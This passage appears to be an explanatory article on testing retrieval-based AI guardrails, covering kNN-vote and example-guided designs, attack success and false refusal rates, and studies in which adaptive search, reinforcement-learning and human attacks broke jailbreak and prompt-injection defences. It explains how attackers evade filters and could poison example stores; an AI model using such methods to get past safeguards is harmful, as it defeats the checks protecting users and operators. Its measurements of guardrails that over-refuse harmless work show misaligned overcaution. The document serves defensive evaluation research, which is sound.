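# How to evaluate guardrail robustness against attackers who know the retrieval step

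## How does a guardrail with a retrieval step decide?

A guardrail is a classifier that blocks or allows text going into or coming out of an AI model. Companies use guardrails because a large language model's safety training fails against some jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model produce what it was trained to refuse. Most guardrails in production are themselves language models, trained on labelled examples of harmful and harmless text. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the verdict depends only on the input and those weights.

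Some guardrails include a retrieval step, which searches a store of labelled examples for the ones most similar to the incoming text. The verdict then depends partly on the examples it returns. Developers like this design because they can change the guardrail by editing the store. But an attacker who knows about the retrieval step can try to word a request to influence which examples come back, as well as how the guardrail judges the request, and may also be able to tamper with the store.

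### The working parts

The first step is the encoder, a model that turns a text into an embedding, which is a list of numbers arranged so that texts with related meanings usually get similar lists. One small encoder in common use, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, outputs 384 numbers for a text of any length. It also drops everything after the first 256 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), as Ronchetti (2026) points out in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*. Text beyond that point has no effect on the embedding.

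The example store holds texts that somebody has already judged, along with their embeddings. Developers call it a bank, a library, a knowledge base or a memory. In *Class-RAG*, Chen, Shen and colleagues at Meta (2024) gave each entry four fields: the prompt, a safe or unsafe label, the embedding and a short explanation of the label. They chose the 7,050 entries in their main store by grouping a much larger training set into clusters of similar prompts and keeping the most central prompt of each cluster.

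Next comes the search. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings $u$ and $v$:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}=\frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}}$$

Cosine similarity runs from −1 to 1, and two embeddings that point the same way score 1 whatever their lengths. For the two-number embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top of the fraction is 24 and the bottom is 5 × 5, so the similarity is 0.96. Cosine distance is 1 minus the similarity. Top-k retrieval computes the similarity between the input and the stored entries and returns the k entries with the highest similarity. For large stores, the search is often approximate and skips most of the comparisons.

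Class-RAG uses the straight-line distance between embeddings instead of cosine similarity. If every embedding has length 1, both measures rank the entries identically, because the squared distance equals 2 − 2cos(u, v). If the lengths vary, the rankings can differ, so a tester needs to know which measure a guardrail uses.

The decision stage turns the input and the retrieved entries into a verdict. Most of the differences between designs are in this stage, which can be a few lines of arithmetic or a language model with eight billion parameters.

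*Adversarial Distilled Retrieval-Augmented Guarding Model for Online Malicious Intent Detection* (Guo, Bian and colleagues, 2025) describes how new entries reach the store in ADRAG, a guardrail developed at Apple. Users report queries, and operations staff review flagged ones. People and grader models then label each query, which enters the store only if there are enough labels and they all agree. A language model also writes synthetic examples from the safety policy to cover threats that have not yet appeared in real traffic. The public therefore has some influence over what the store contains, though the agreement rule limits it.

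### Two requests through a store of six examples

Suppose a guardrail has six stored examples and receives two requests. The harmless one is "How do I kill a process that won't stop?" and the harmful one is "How do I get into my ex's email?" The similarity scores below are invented.

| Stored example | Label | Similarity to the harmless request | Similarity to the harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|
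| How do I force a frozen program to quit? | allow | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| What kills weeds in a gravel path? | allow | 0.52 | 0.15 |
| How do I reset my email password? | allow | 0.41 | 0.79 |
| How do I kill a neighbour's dog without getting caught? | block | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| Help me guess a stranger's email password. | block | 0.30 | 0.81 |
| How can I read my partner's messages in secret? | block | 0.27 | 0.70 |

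With k = 3, the search for the harmless request returns the frozen program (0.86), the neighbour's dog (0.58) and the weeds (0.52). The dog example is returned only because of the word "kill". Two of the three labels are "allow", so a plain majority vote lets the request through. A vote can also give closer examples more weight, such as 1 divided by their cosine distance. The weights are then about 7.1, 2.4 and 2.1, and the "block" share of the total is 0.21, well under a cut-off of 0.5.

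For the harmful request, the search returns the stranger's password (0.81), the password reset (0.79) and the partner's messages (0.70). The "block" share is 0.64, so the guardrail blocks the request. If a slightly different wording had raised the similarity to the password-reset example from 0.79 to 0.82, a guardrail with k = 1 would have allowed the request, but the weighted vote of three would still have blocked it, with a share of 0.61.

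*RAR* (2025), short for retrieval augmented rejection, uses an even simpler rule. It rejects a query if any document flagged as negative appears in the top k with a similarity above a set threshold. A threshold of 0.60 gets both toy requests right, but at 0.55 the rule wrongly blocks the frozen-process question because its similarity to the flagged document about the dog is above the threshold.

### Letting the neighbours vote

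kNNGuard is a full-scale version of the vote. Abdelfattah, Nasiri and Garraghan (2026), in *kNNGuard*, introduced it in July 2026 as a guardrail that needs no training. Its recommended store is tiny, with 50 prompts to allow and 50 to reject. The unusual part is where its embeddings come from. It has an ordinary sentence encoder, but it also runs each prompt through an off-the-shelf language model and takes the model's hidden activations, the intermediate numbers that the network computes on the way to an output.

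Ronchetti sets out the procedure in detail:

1. The guardrail takes the activations at the prompt's last token from nine layers spread evenly through the network. It rescales them using the mean and spread of the stored prompts.
2. In each layer it finds the 13 nearest stored prompts by cosine distance and computes the weighted vote from the toy example. If $y_i$ is 1 for a prompt to reject and 0 for a prompt to allow, and $d_i$ is its distance, the layer's risk score is $\sum (y_i/d_i)\,/\,\sum (1/d_i)$.
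3. It averages the nine scores, giving more weight to layers in which the two groups of stored prompts lie further apart relative to their spread.
4. It computes the same kind of vote from the sentence embeddings.
5. It compares how far each of the two scores lies from 0.5. If one is further away by more than 0.1, that score becomes the final score. Otherwise the guardrail blends them.

Step 5 can let a confident but wrong branch override a correct branch that is less confident. Suppose the activations give a harmful request a risk of 0.7 and the sentence embeddings give it 0.1. The second score is further from the midpoint (0.4 against 0.2), so the final score is 0.1, and the request passes at a cut-off of 0.5.

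The vote also assumes that new inputs resemble the stored ones in ways unrelated to harm, such as length. Ronchetti tested kNNGuard with a store of short prompts on inputs of different lengths. The test measured AUROC, the probability that a random harmful input gets a higher risk score than a random harmless one (0.5 is chance). On a content-moderation dataset, the activation branch averaged 0.742 for inputs of up to 256 tokens and 0.554 for inputs of more than 1,000, without any attack. Long inputs land in a different region of the activation space from short ones, so their nearest neighbours are a poor guide to whether they are harmful. Adding a second store of longer prompts, used whenever the input is long, raised the 0.554 to 0.722.

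### Giving the examples to a classifier

In example-guided classification, the guardrail passes the request and its neighbours to a trained classifier. The classifier, rather than a vote among the neighbours, produces the verdict.

Class-RAG retrieves the two nearest safe examples and the two nearest unsafe ones, with their explanations. Because the labels are always evenly split, the classifier, a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama-3-8b, has to work from the content. For the frozen-process question in the toy store, it would receive the frozen program and the weeds as safe examples, and the dog and the stranger's password as unsafe ones. It outputs a single token, and the probability of "unsafe" is the risk score.

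The guardrail's verdict depends heavily on the examples it retrieves. Chen and colleagues at Meta tested the classifier on I2P++, a set of image-generation prompts unlike its training data, and measured the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. The classifier scored 0.229 with its original store and 0.791 after they added 1,691 examples, without any retraining. The added examples came from the validation portions of I2P++ and one other test dataset, so the result shows the gain when the store already contains examples similar to the incoming prompts. One should not expect as large a gain for a kind of harm that has no examples in the store. When the developers flipped the labels in the store, many of the verdicts also flipped.

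ADRAG works on the same principle with a much smaller classifier of 149 million parameters. It joins the query and the K nearest labelled examples into one input, or classifies the query alone if the search returns nothing. Guo and colleagues give the example of a music app user who asks for songs like "I Deserve to Bleed". A classifier may well flag the request if nothing indicates that this is a song title, and a stored example can supply that information. Retrieval adds about 2 milliseconds, and the whole check takes under 6.

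Retrieved examples can also mislead a guardrail. If someone writes that they dislike the colour black, the nearest neighbour may be a racist sentence about Black people, because the words overlap. Guo and colleagues found that 71% of retrieved contexts were misleading on Dynahate, a hate-speech dataset. On that dataset, a classifier without retrieval had an F1 score (a combined measure of accuracy, where 1 is best) of 0.528, while one trained with retrieved examples scored 0.471. Training on deliberately corrupted contexts raised the retrieval classifier's score to 0.516, still slightly below the score without retrieval. Retrieval with this training helped on the other five datasets in the experiment, so this is a weakness of particular neighbourhoods in the store.

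*Retrieval-Augmented Defense* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) fills the store with known jailbreaks instead of ordinary labelled requests. The system uses the retrieved jailbreaks to infer what the user is really asking for and which jailbreak strategy the prompt follows.

### Retrieving written rules

A store can also hold entries other than examples. *MEMBRANE* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, June 2026) describes a store of written "cells", each of which pairs the conditions for blocking a request with a description of similar-looking requests to allow. In the toy case, a cell might block attempts to enter someone else's account and allow questions about recovering one's own. Each cell also records the attack strategy, such as wrapping a request in a fictional story, which is meant to let one cell cover the same trick across many topics.

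The guardrail decides in three steps. First, the encoder embeds the request, and the search ranks cells by cosine similarity and deliberately returns more than are needed. Second, a language model that Choi and colleagues call the critic marks each cell as applying, maybe applying or not applying, and the system discards the cells that don't apply. Third, the remaining cells go into the prompt of a guard model, which gives the verdict and can decide against what the cells suggest. In the main experiments, the critic and the guard were both Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model.

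The system writes its own cells. After an interaction, one component chooses whether to create, update or delete a cell or leave the store unchanged, and another drafts the text. A check that uses no language model then rejects drafts that are malformed, duplicate an existing cell or would exceed the store's capacity. An attacker who can influence those interactions might be able to change what the system stores, so Choi and colleagues tested for poisoning.

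When Choi and colleagues removed the paired blocking and allowing conditions from the cells, the share of harmless agent tasks that the system refused rose from 6.3% to 20.5%, while the share of harmful tasks that got through fell from 25.9% to 19.4%. The written exceptions therefore greatly reduce needless refusals but let some extra attacks succeed.

Safety Context Retrieval, introduced by Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) in *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval*, is a similar method with no separate guardrail. It retrieves up to four harmful requests, each paired with a safe reply, from a store that initially holds 50,000 such pairs. It adds these examples of refusals to the protected model's prompt before the model answers the user. The protected model is therefore also the decision stage, and there is no separate verdict to inspect.

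### Why developers want a store they can edit

The main attraction of a retrieval step is that building or changing a store is faster than training a model. Chen and colleagues at Meta estimate that changing Class-RAG's store takes minutes to hours, while retraining a model takes several days to weeks. Mindgard, the security company that developed kNNGuard with Lancaster University, reports in its explanation of the method, *kNNGuard* (2026), that building the 100-prompt store took 7.95 seconds. Building a store from 13,854 prompts took 6.89 minutes, while fine-tuning the same base model took 6.97 hours.

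These figures leave out the time it takes to find a new attack and label examples of it, which is the slow part. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the longer process at Sangfor, a Chinese technology company. Adapting the company's guardrail to a new threat took 40 to 90 hours by hand and 16 to 24 with an automated retraining system. A store therefore probably saves hours rather than weeks at a company that has automated its retraining. Smaller operators may not be able to retrain at all. *LiSA* (2026) describes deployments where failures are rare and the only feedback is an occasional user report, which is too little to keep retraining a classifier but enough to add an entry to a store.

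Microsoft's commercial service Azure AI Content Safety already lets customers choose between two versions of *Custom categories*. The "standard" version trains a model, which can take several hours. The "rapid" version, meant for emerging incidents, matches text using embedding search with a lightweight classifier.

A store can only contain attacks that somebody has already seen. Ming and colleagues add that stored attacks generalise weakly to their variants. The Membrane results partly contradict this. When Choi and colleagues tested a store built from one jailbreak method against other methods, it kept 87 to 88% of its combined score on average. They also left one method at a time out of the store. When the missing method was PAP, which rewrites harmful requests in persuasive language, 73.9% of harmful agent tasks got past the guard. Updating the store on a stream of such requests reduced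 this to 34.5%, but only after the first attacks had succeeded. Refusals of harmless tasks rose from 5.1% to 17.0% over the same stream.

### The two basic error rates

A guardrail can err by letting a harmful request through or by blocking a harmless one. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that succeed, and the false refusal rate is the share of harmless inputs that the guardrail blocks. Either rate alone is easy to reduce to zero, because a guardrail can block everything to stop all attacks or allow everything to avoid false refusals.

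Real systems come close to both extremes. Choi and colleagues compared defences on AgentHarm, a benchmark with 176 harmful tasks for AI agents and 176 harmless counterparts. The figures below are for PAIR, an attack in which one language model keeps rewriting a request in response to the target's replies. TrustAgent adds written safety rules to an agent's planning, and GuardAgent retrieves from a memory of past interactions.

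| Defence | Attack success rate | False refusal rate | Combined score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | 0.0% | 2.2 |
| TrustAgent | 4.0% | 85.2% | 25.6 |
| GuardAgent | 10.8% | 52.3% | 62.2 |
| Membrane | 44.3% | 7.4% | 69.5 |

Judged by attack success alone, TrustAgent is the best defence in the table. It also refuses most of the harmless work. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the share of harmful tasks refused and the share of harmless tasks accepted, so a very bad result on either side drags it down. (It shares the name F1 with the standard measure built from precision and recall, and the two are not comparable.)

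Membrane has the highest combined score (F1) but lets through more than four times as many harmful tasks as GuardAgent. Choi and colleagues argue that a guard that refuses half of all harmless tasks is not deployable, which seems right for a general assistant. For an agent that can move money or run laboratory equipment, an operator might well prefer GuardAgent. F1 treats both kinds of error as equally bad, but the operator has to decide how serious each kind is.

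The share of requests that are harmful also matters. If 10 out of 10,000 requests were harmful, a guard with Membrane's error rates would block about 740 harmless requests and admit four harmful ones. It would probably block fewer harmless requests in practice, because AgentHarm's harmless tasks are designed to resemble the harmful ones, and ordinary requests are easier to judge.

Both rates also depend on the threshold. In the toy store, lowering it from 0.60 to 0.55 blocked an innocent question. If a developer measures the attack success rate at a strict threshold and the false refusal rate at a lenient one, the results come from two different guardrails.

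Evaluations also differ in what they count as one attack. Choi and colleagues count any harmful task that the system does not refuse, so even a clumsy or incomplete attempt by the agent is a success. Others count attempts or goals. If an attacker makes 20 attempts at each of 100 harmful goals, and exactly one attempt works for 50 of them, the attack success rate is 2.5% per attempt and 50% per goal. The per-goal rate is the one that matters to an attacker who can keep trying.

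## Why did defences that passed fixed tests fail against adaptive attacks?

A static test tries a fixed set of existing attacks on a defence, usually ones written against other systems. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs or optimises the input against that specific defence and usually revises it after each failure. Many language model defences blocked nearly every attack in static tests but failed in most cases when researchers attacked them adaptively.

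Part of the reason is mathematical. Take one harmful goal, and let $s(a)$ be 1 if the input $a$ achieves it despite the defence and 0 if it doesn't. A static test with $n$ old attacks measures an average, while an attacker only needs the best input in the whole set $A$ of inputs they could send:

$$\text{static test: }\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s(a_i)\qquad\qquad\text{attacker: }\ \max_{a\in A}\,s(a)$$

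A guardrail can block every attack in a fixed test and still let through an attack designed to beat it. Suppose it blocks all of 1,000 old jailbreaks. If they were randomly sampled from some source, we can be 95% confident that at most about 0.3% of jailbreaks from that source would get through. But that limit doesn't apply to jailbreaks from an attacker who has studied the guardrail, because they come from a different source.

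Old attacks also make a defence look more robust than it is, because the developers have often seen them and may have trained on them. The developers of a retrieval guardrail may even have put the same attacks in the example store, in which case the test mostly checks whether the search can find an existing entry.

The number of attempts an attacker can make also matters. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for prompt injection against its model Claude Opus 4.5. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page or an email. The attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, a hundred attempts would succeed about 99% of the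 time. The actual rate is lower, presumably because some goals are much harder than others. Even so, the one-attempt figure understates the success rate of an attacker who can try a hundred times by a factor of about 13.

### Earlier failures in image classification

Defences for image classifiers had already failed in this way. An adversarial example is an image altered very slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. By 2017 several groups had proposed detectors to flag such images, a role roughly like that of a guardrail for a language model. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten of these detectors. Many missed adversarial examples even when the attacker knew nothing about the detector, and all ten failed when Carlini and Wagner tailored the attack to each one.

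The standard attack on an image classifier follows the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to increase the classifier's error. Some defences made the gradient useless without removing the adversarial examples, so the standard attack failed and the defences looked robust. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) developed ways around this problem and tried them on nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference. They circumvented six completely and one partially.

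By 2020 developers ran their own adaptive tests on nearly every new defence, but this didn't solve the problem. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose thirteen defences from leading conferences, almost all of them with adaptive tests, and circumvented every one. Most were no more robust than an undefended classifier.

Many of the developers' tests reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one. Some optimised a poor proxy for success, so even a perfect optimiser could have missed a working attack. The attacks that did work were consistently simpler than those in the original papers. The word "adaptive" in a paper is therefore weak evidence of robustness by itself, and evaluators have to look at how hard the developers tried to break their own defence.

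Tramèr and colleagues also concluded that adaptive attacks could not be automated, because no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences. That conclusion is less convincing now that a language model can read a description of a defence and adjust its attack to suit.

### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations applied these lessons to language models. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The defences came from four families:

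- Prompting defences change the text that the protected model receives. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds a passage optimised to prevent jailbreaks.
- Training defences fine-tune the protected model on examples of attacks. These were Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign.
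- Filters are separate models that flag suspicious text. These were Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor.
- Secret-knowledge defences (Data Sentinel and MELON) depend on something that the attacker supposedly doesn't know.

All the attacks repeated the same loop of proposing inputs, scoring how well they worked, and using the best ones to update the next proposals. The four kinds of attack differed in what proposed the inputs.

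A gradient attack uses the protected model's internals to choose which tokens to swap. In the reinforcement-learning attack, a language model made five successive attempts per session, with 32 sessions for each test case, and training adjusted its weights to favour attempts that scored well. The attacking model also received the methods section of the paper describing the defence. The search attack kept a pool of past attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote them, and a second model graded the results from 1 to 10. The last kind was human red-teaming, in which people attack the system by hand.

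Nasr and colleagues tested each defence with the attacks they thought most likely to work, and never used all four attacks on the same defence. They tested eight defences against prompt injection with the search and human attackers on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office and travel tasks for AI agents. They tested the other four with reinforcement learning, and RPO with the gradient attack as well.

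AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, while the search succeeded in over 95% of cases. The reported attack success rate against MetaSecAlign was 2%, and the search reached 96%. Reinforcement learning succeeded in 98% of cases against RPO, in 100% against Circuit Breakers, and in every case tried against StruQ. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) reports that Schwinn and Geisler also reached 100% on both released Circuit Breakers models with only three changes to an attack from the original evaluation.

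These percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because the benchmarks, protected models and attacks differed. The study also assumed that attackers have plenty of computing power, because its aim was to test whether a defence could be broken, not how much computing that would take. But the search rarely needed all 800 queries allowed per scenario, and it usually levelled off after 100 to 200. In successful attacks on an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of queries before the first success was between 13 and 46, depending on the defence.

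Automated scoring also caused some problems. Against StruQ, the attacking model learned to raise its score by repeating a string many times, which revealed little about the defence. Nasr and colleagues checked all the attacks by hand to rule out such successes.

### The four filters

Of the twelve defences, the filters are most like the guardrails described earlier. Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard and PIGuard are versions of BERT, a small language model, fine-tuned on harmless prompts and known attacks. Model Armor is a proprietary Google product. The figures below are for an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The static attack is a single template from AgentDojo, and the last column shows the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed with the filter in place.

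| Filter | Static attack success | Search attack success | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI Detector | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

PIGuard is the clearest case of a filter that passed a static test and failed an adaptive one. PromptGuard and Model Armor barely reduced the success of the static attack, so a static test on this model would have revealed their weakness if the tester had also run the agent without a filter.

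That comparison matters even more with a stronger model. When the agent ran on GPT-5 Mini, the static attack succeeded 0% of the time with or without a filter, so any filter would have looked perfect. The search attack succeeded in 75% of scenarios both without a filter and with PromptGuard, 56% with Model Armor and 49% with PIGuard. Model Armor and PIGuard therefore gave some protection, but the static test couldn't have distinguished them from PromptGuard.

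PIGuard resisted attacks, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the Gemini agent completed from 74% to 39%. Nasr and colleagues reasonably doubt that PIGuard would still resist attacks if somebody tuned it to an acceptable false refusal rate.

The filters failed because many of the successful injections looked like routine workplace notices, with no obvious sign of harm or of an attempt to override the user. A classifier that is given such a notice out of context can't flag it without also flagging real ones. The attacker's search also benefited from receiving each filter's verdict and confidence score after every attempt. An attacker who could see only whether the agent followed the injected instructions would have less information and might need more queries.

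None of the four filters is described as having a retrieval step. Three are classifiers with fixed weights, and Model Armor's design isn't public. The results are direct evidence about classifiers that learn from known attacks, but only indirect evidence about guardrails that look up known attacks in a store. Those guardrails share the main weakness, because they also compare new text with old examples.

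### People against automated search

The human attack was an online competition with $20,000 in prizes, in which over 500 participants collectively beat all 40 challenges. They did not know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence, but they could see the agent's reasoning and actions.

The search attack and the competition shared 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in each of them, while the search succeeded in 69%. The comparison favours the people because up to several hundred of them attempted each scenario and the search had one run. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search did better than the other two. This suggests that in 2025 an automated search was about as good as a skilled person, and a crowd was better than either.

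Success rates per attempt were far lower. In the PromptGuard challenge on one setting of GPT-5 Mini, only 1.0% of submissions succeeded. For five of the six models tested with PromptGuard, the success rate per submission was higher with the filter than without it. PromptGuard is very unlikely to have helped the attackers. More likely, the challenges with and without it drew different people, or the same people at different stages of practice, so the rate per submission is weak evidence of how well the filter works.

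### Retests in 2026

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) retested seven defences from the same four families, using smaller protected models. When PIGuard protected Qwen3-4B, static attacks succeeded 3.3% of the time on average, and six adaptive attacks averaged 33.8%. The static attacks were tested on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40, chosen because the undefended model was already vulnerable to them. A fairer comparison is with the undefended model on the same 40 cases, where the adaptive attacks averaged 32.1%, so PIGuard gave no measurable protection against them.

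MetaSecAlign did much better in this study, where adaptive attacks had an average success rate of 12.5%, compared with the 96% that the search had reached in 2025. However, the two tests used different protected models and different attackers, and the attackers in this study were mostly small open models with at most a few hundred queries. The same caution applies to RETA, the defence that He and colleagues propose. It held the six attacks to an average success rate of 2.9%, but nobody knows how it would fare against a stronger attacker.

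They trace the failures to a shared design choice. All the defences check whether a text looks or behaves like a known injection, but none checks whether the agent's next action follows from the user's request. An attacker can therefore keep the same goal and change the features that the defence inspects.

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, tested web-agent defences against deceptive pop-ups that lead an agent to download a file, enter login details or grant a permission. One defence, SnapGuard, cut the success rate of fixed attack pages to 15.9% for agents that read a page's list of clickable elements as well as a screenshot. But nearly all its alarms came from a check on the screenshot's visual complexity, and most of the pages happened to have plain borders. After at most ten rounds of adaptation, which could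 include changes to the background, the attacks succeeded 80.6% of the time.

Adaptation explains less of the benchmark's average adaptive success rate of about 92% than it seems to. Undefended agents fell for the new fixed pages 89 to 92% of the time, and most of the defences hardly changed this. Several of the same defences had reduced attack success to nearly zero on an older set of pop-ups that openly stated their malicious purpose, but a new static test was enough to break them. Two of the failed defences classify a page by its image or text embedding, the closest these tests come to a retrieval step, and neither flagged any of the fixed attack pages.

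Zhang and colleagues then retrained one detector on their attack pages. The attack success rate on the fixed pages fell to 0%, but false alarms on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 38.9% for one type of agent and 76.7% for the other. They report no new adaptive attack on the retrained detector, so the 0% applies only to the fixed pages. Guardrails that learn by adding entries to a store may face a similar trade-off, as Membrane did when its refusals of harmless tasks more than tripled during updates.

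The protected models have become harder to attack. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) report in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that, by autumn 2026, attacks carried over from a large public red-teaming contest succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models. They then built a stronger attacker, in which 16 AI agents share notes and together make up to 320 attempts per scenario. The injected instructions were for harmless but irrelevant actions, so a model couldn't resist them simply by recognising harm.

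The most robust model tested was Gemini 4 Argon. Attacking agents that also ran on Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 13% of the 100 scenarios within 150 attempts and in 34% with the full budget. Agents running on weaker models succeeded in at most about 3% within 150 attempts. A tester who had only the weaker attackers would have concluded that the model was almost perfectly robust.

Attackers also did much better when they could learn from one scenario to the next. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, the strongest attacker succeeded within 150 attempts in 65% of scenarios when it started each one with no stored strategies, and in 95% when it could save and reuse strategies that had worked.

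These results are for models without guardrails, since Kurakin and colleagues switched off the safety classifiers and other external defences. In a smaller experiment on 80 AgentDojo scenarios, they left Gemini 3.6 Flash's external defences on. A version of their attack with a different attacking model succeeded in 6 scenarios within 25 queries, while the only reproducible open-source alternative they could find succeeded in 2. The low rate could be due to the defences, the 25-query limit or AgentDojo's openly malicious goals, and we can't tell from this experiment how much each contributed.

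### Defences that held

A few defences have survived adaptive tests. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot holding three secrets, under nine configurations, against an automated attacker that sent ten prompts per round for up to 500 rounds. Most of the defences leaked only a little in the first 25 rounds. With more time, each of the five defences used alone without an output filter leaked nearly everything. The one most like a guardrail, which combined fixed patterns with a language-model classifier on the input, failed first, at round 39. The last of the five failed at round 277.

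Only the two configurations with output filtering had no recorded leaks in 15,000 attacks. The filter is ordinary application code that blocks any reply containing a piece of the secret prompt, so no wording in an attack can override it. But the lack of recorded leaks is partly a result of the scoring, which, like the filter, counted only exact matches. Both would have missed a secret that the chatbot paraphrased or spelled out in code.

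The filter also made less difference than the headline result suggests. With all the other defences combined but no filter, the system leaked in 23 of 5,000 attacks, and the worst leak scored 0.10. A single exposed secret would have scored at least 0.30, so this combination also protected all three secrets, at least from exact copying. The filter also needs a short list of strings to block, and no such list exists for harmful content in general. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing.

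Another approach is to restrict what an agent can do, whatever text it has read. Progent checks each of an agent's actions against a set of rules. When Narisetty and colleagues tested it with a small open model, it reduced attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written to defeat it succeeded only 2.6% of the time. That attack used a single hand-written template, so a determined attacker might do better. Most defences of this type have faced only static tests. The 2025 study left out a related group of defences, which plan an agent's actions before it reads untrusted text, because their design would have blocked most of the study's attacks.

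One counter-example is a safety classifier, the type of defence closest to a guardrail. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), GPT-5.1 rewrote 30 harmful prompts up to 20 times each to get them past a fine-tuned classifier, and received the classifier's score after every attempt. It succeeded with one prompt, but with such a small sample, the true success rate could plausibly be as high as 17%. The researchers also didn't try the stronger search methods.

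Harmful requests may be harder to disguise than prompt injections. A rewritten request still has to ask for the harmful thing, whereas an injection can ask for something as ordinary as sending an email. If so, the prompt-injection results overstate how easily an attacker could get past a guardrail that looks for harmful content. But this attacker's limit of 20 queries could explain the result equally well, since the median successful search against the four filters on Gemini 2.5 Pro took between 21 and 46 queries, depending on the filter.

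## What happened to earlier defences built on nearest-neighbour search?

The closest precedents for guardrails with a retrieval step come from image classification, where several groups built defences on nearest-neighbour search from 2018 onwards. Some of these defences classify an image by a vote among its nearest neighbours, much as kNNGuard does with prompts. Others, called stateful defences, store past queries and act when a new one is too similar to them, because a run of similar queries suggests that somebody is searching for an adversarial example. Both types did well in their developers' own tests, some of which were adaptive, but much worse when other researchers attacked them.

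### Voting among stored images

Papernot and McDaniel introduced Deep k-Nearest Neighbors in 2018. It runs an image through an ordinary neural network, finds the training images with the most similar activations in each layer, and counts their labels across the layers. It also gives each prediction a credibility score, which is low if the neighbours disagree more than they do for ordinary images. Low scores were meant to reveal adversarial examples. Dubey and colleagues introduced a defence for web-scale image collections in 2019. It merges features from several layers into one embedding and averages the network's outputs for the nearest stored images.

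A neighbour vote is hard to attack with standard methods, for a reason that has little to do with robustness. Let $d(x,x_i)$ be the distance from the input $x$ to stored image $i$, which has label $y_i$, and let $r_k(x)$ be the distance to the $k$-th nearest stored image. The number of votes for label $c$ is

$$V_c(x)=\#\{\,i:\ y_i=c\ \text{ and }\ d(x,x_i)\le r_k(x)\,\}$$

This count is a whole number, so a tiny change to $x$ almost always leaves it the same, and its gradient is zero. The count jumps when one neighbour replaces another, but an attack that follows the gradient can't use it to find the jump, even if the jump is very close.

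In the toy store, a guardrail with k = 1 blocks the harmful request until its similarity to the password-reset example exceeds 0.81, its similarity to the nearest "block" example. The verdict is the same at 0.40 and 0.80, so an attacker who sees only the verdict can't tell whether they are getting closer. An attacker who knows about the retrieval step and can compute the similarities can measure how much of the gap remains after each change.

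Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, attacked a smooth approximation of the vote because the vote itself has no gradient. They assumed an attacker who knew the network, the stored images and the value of k. The defence correctly classified 98.8% of unaltered handwritten digits. When attacks could change each pixel by up to a fifth of the full brightness range, accuracy fell to 88.9% under Papernot and McDaniel's earlier adaptive attack and to 17.4% under the new one.

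The older attack tried to make an image's first-layer activations match those of one particular image from another class. This was harder than necessary, because an attacker only needs enough neighbours with the wrong label, and any such images will do. The developers therefore overestimated the defence's robustness, even though they had adapted their attack to it.

The credibility score helped somewhat against an attack that wasn't designed to raise it. Most of the adversarial examples scored below 0.1, but 28% would have passed a cut-off at that level. The cut-off would also have reduced accuracy on ordinary digits to 91.2%, which is poor for such an easy task.

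### How far off a weak attack can be

A year later, Sitawarin and Wagner (2020) improved their attack and changed how they measured robustness. *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models* looks for the smallest change that fools each classifier, measured as the straight-line distance between the original and altered pixels. A larger average distance means a more robust classifier. An attack may miss the smallest change, so its result is an upper limit on robustness, and a weak attack sets that limit too high.

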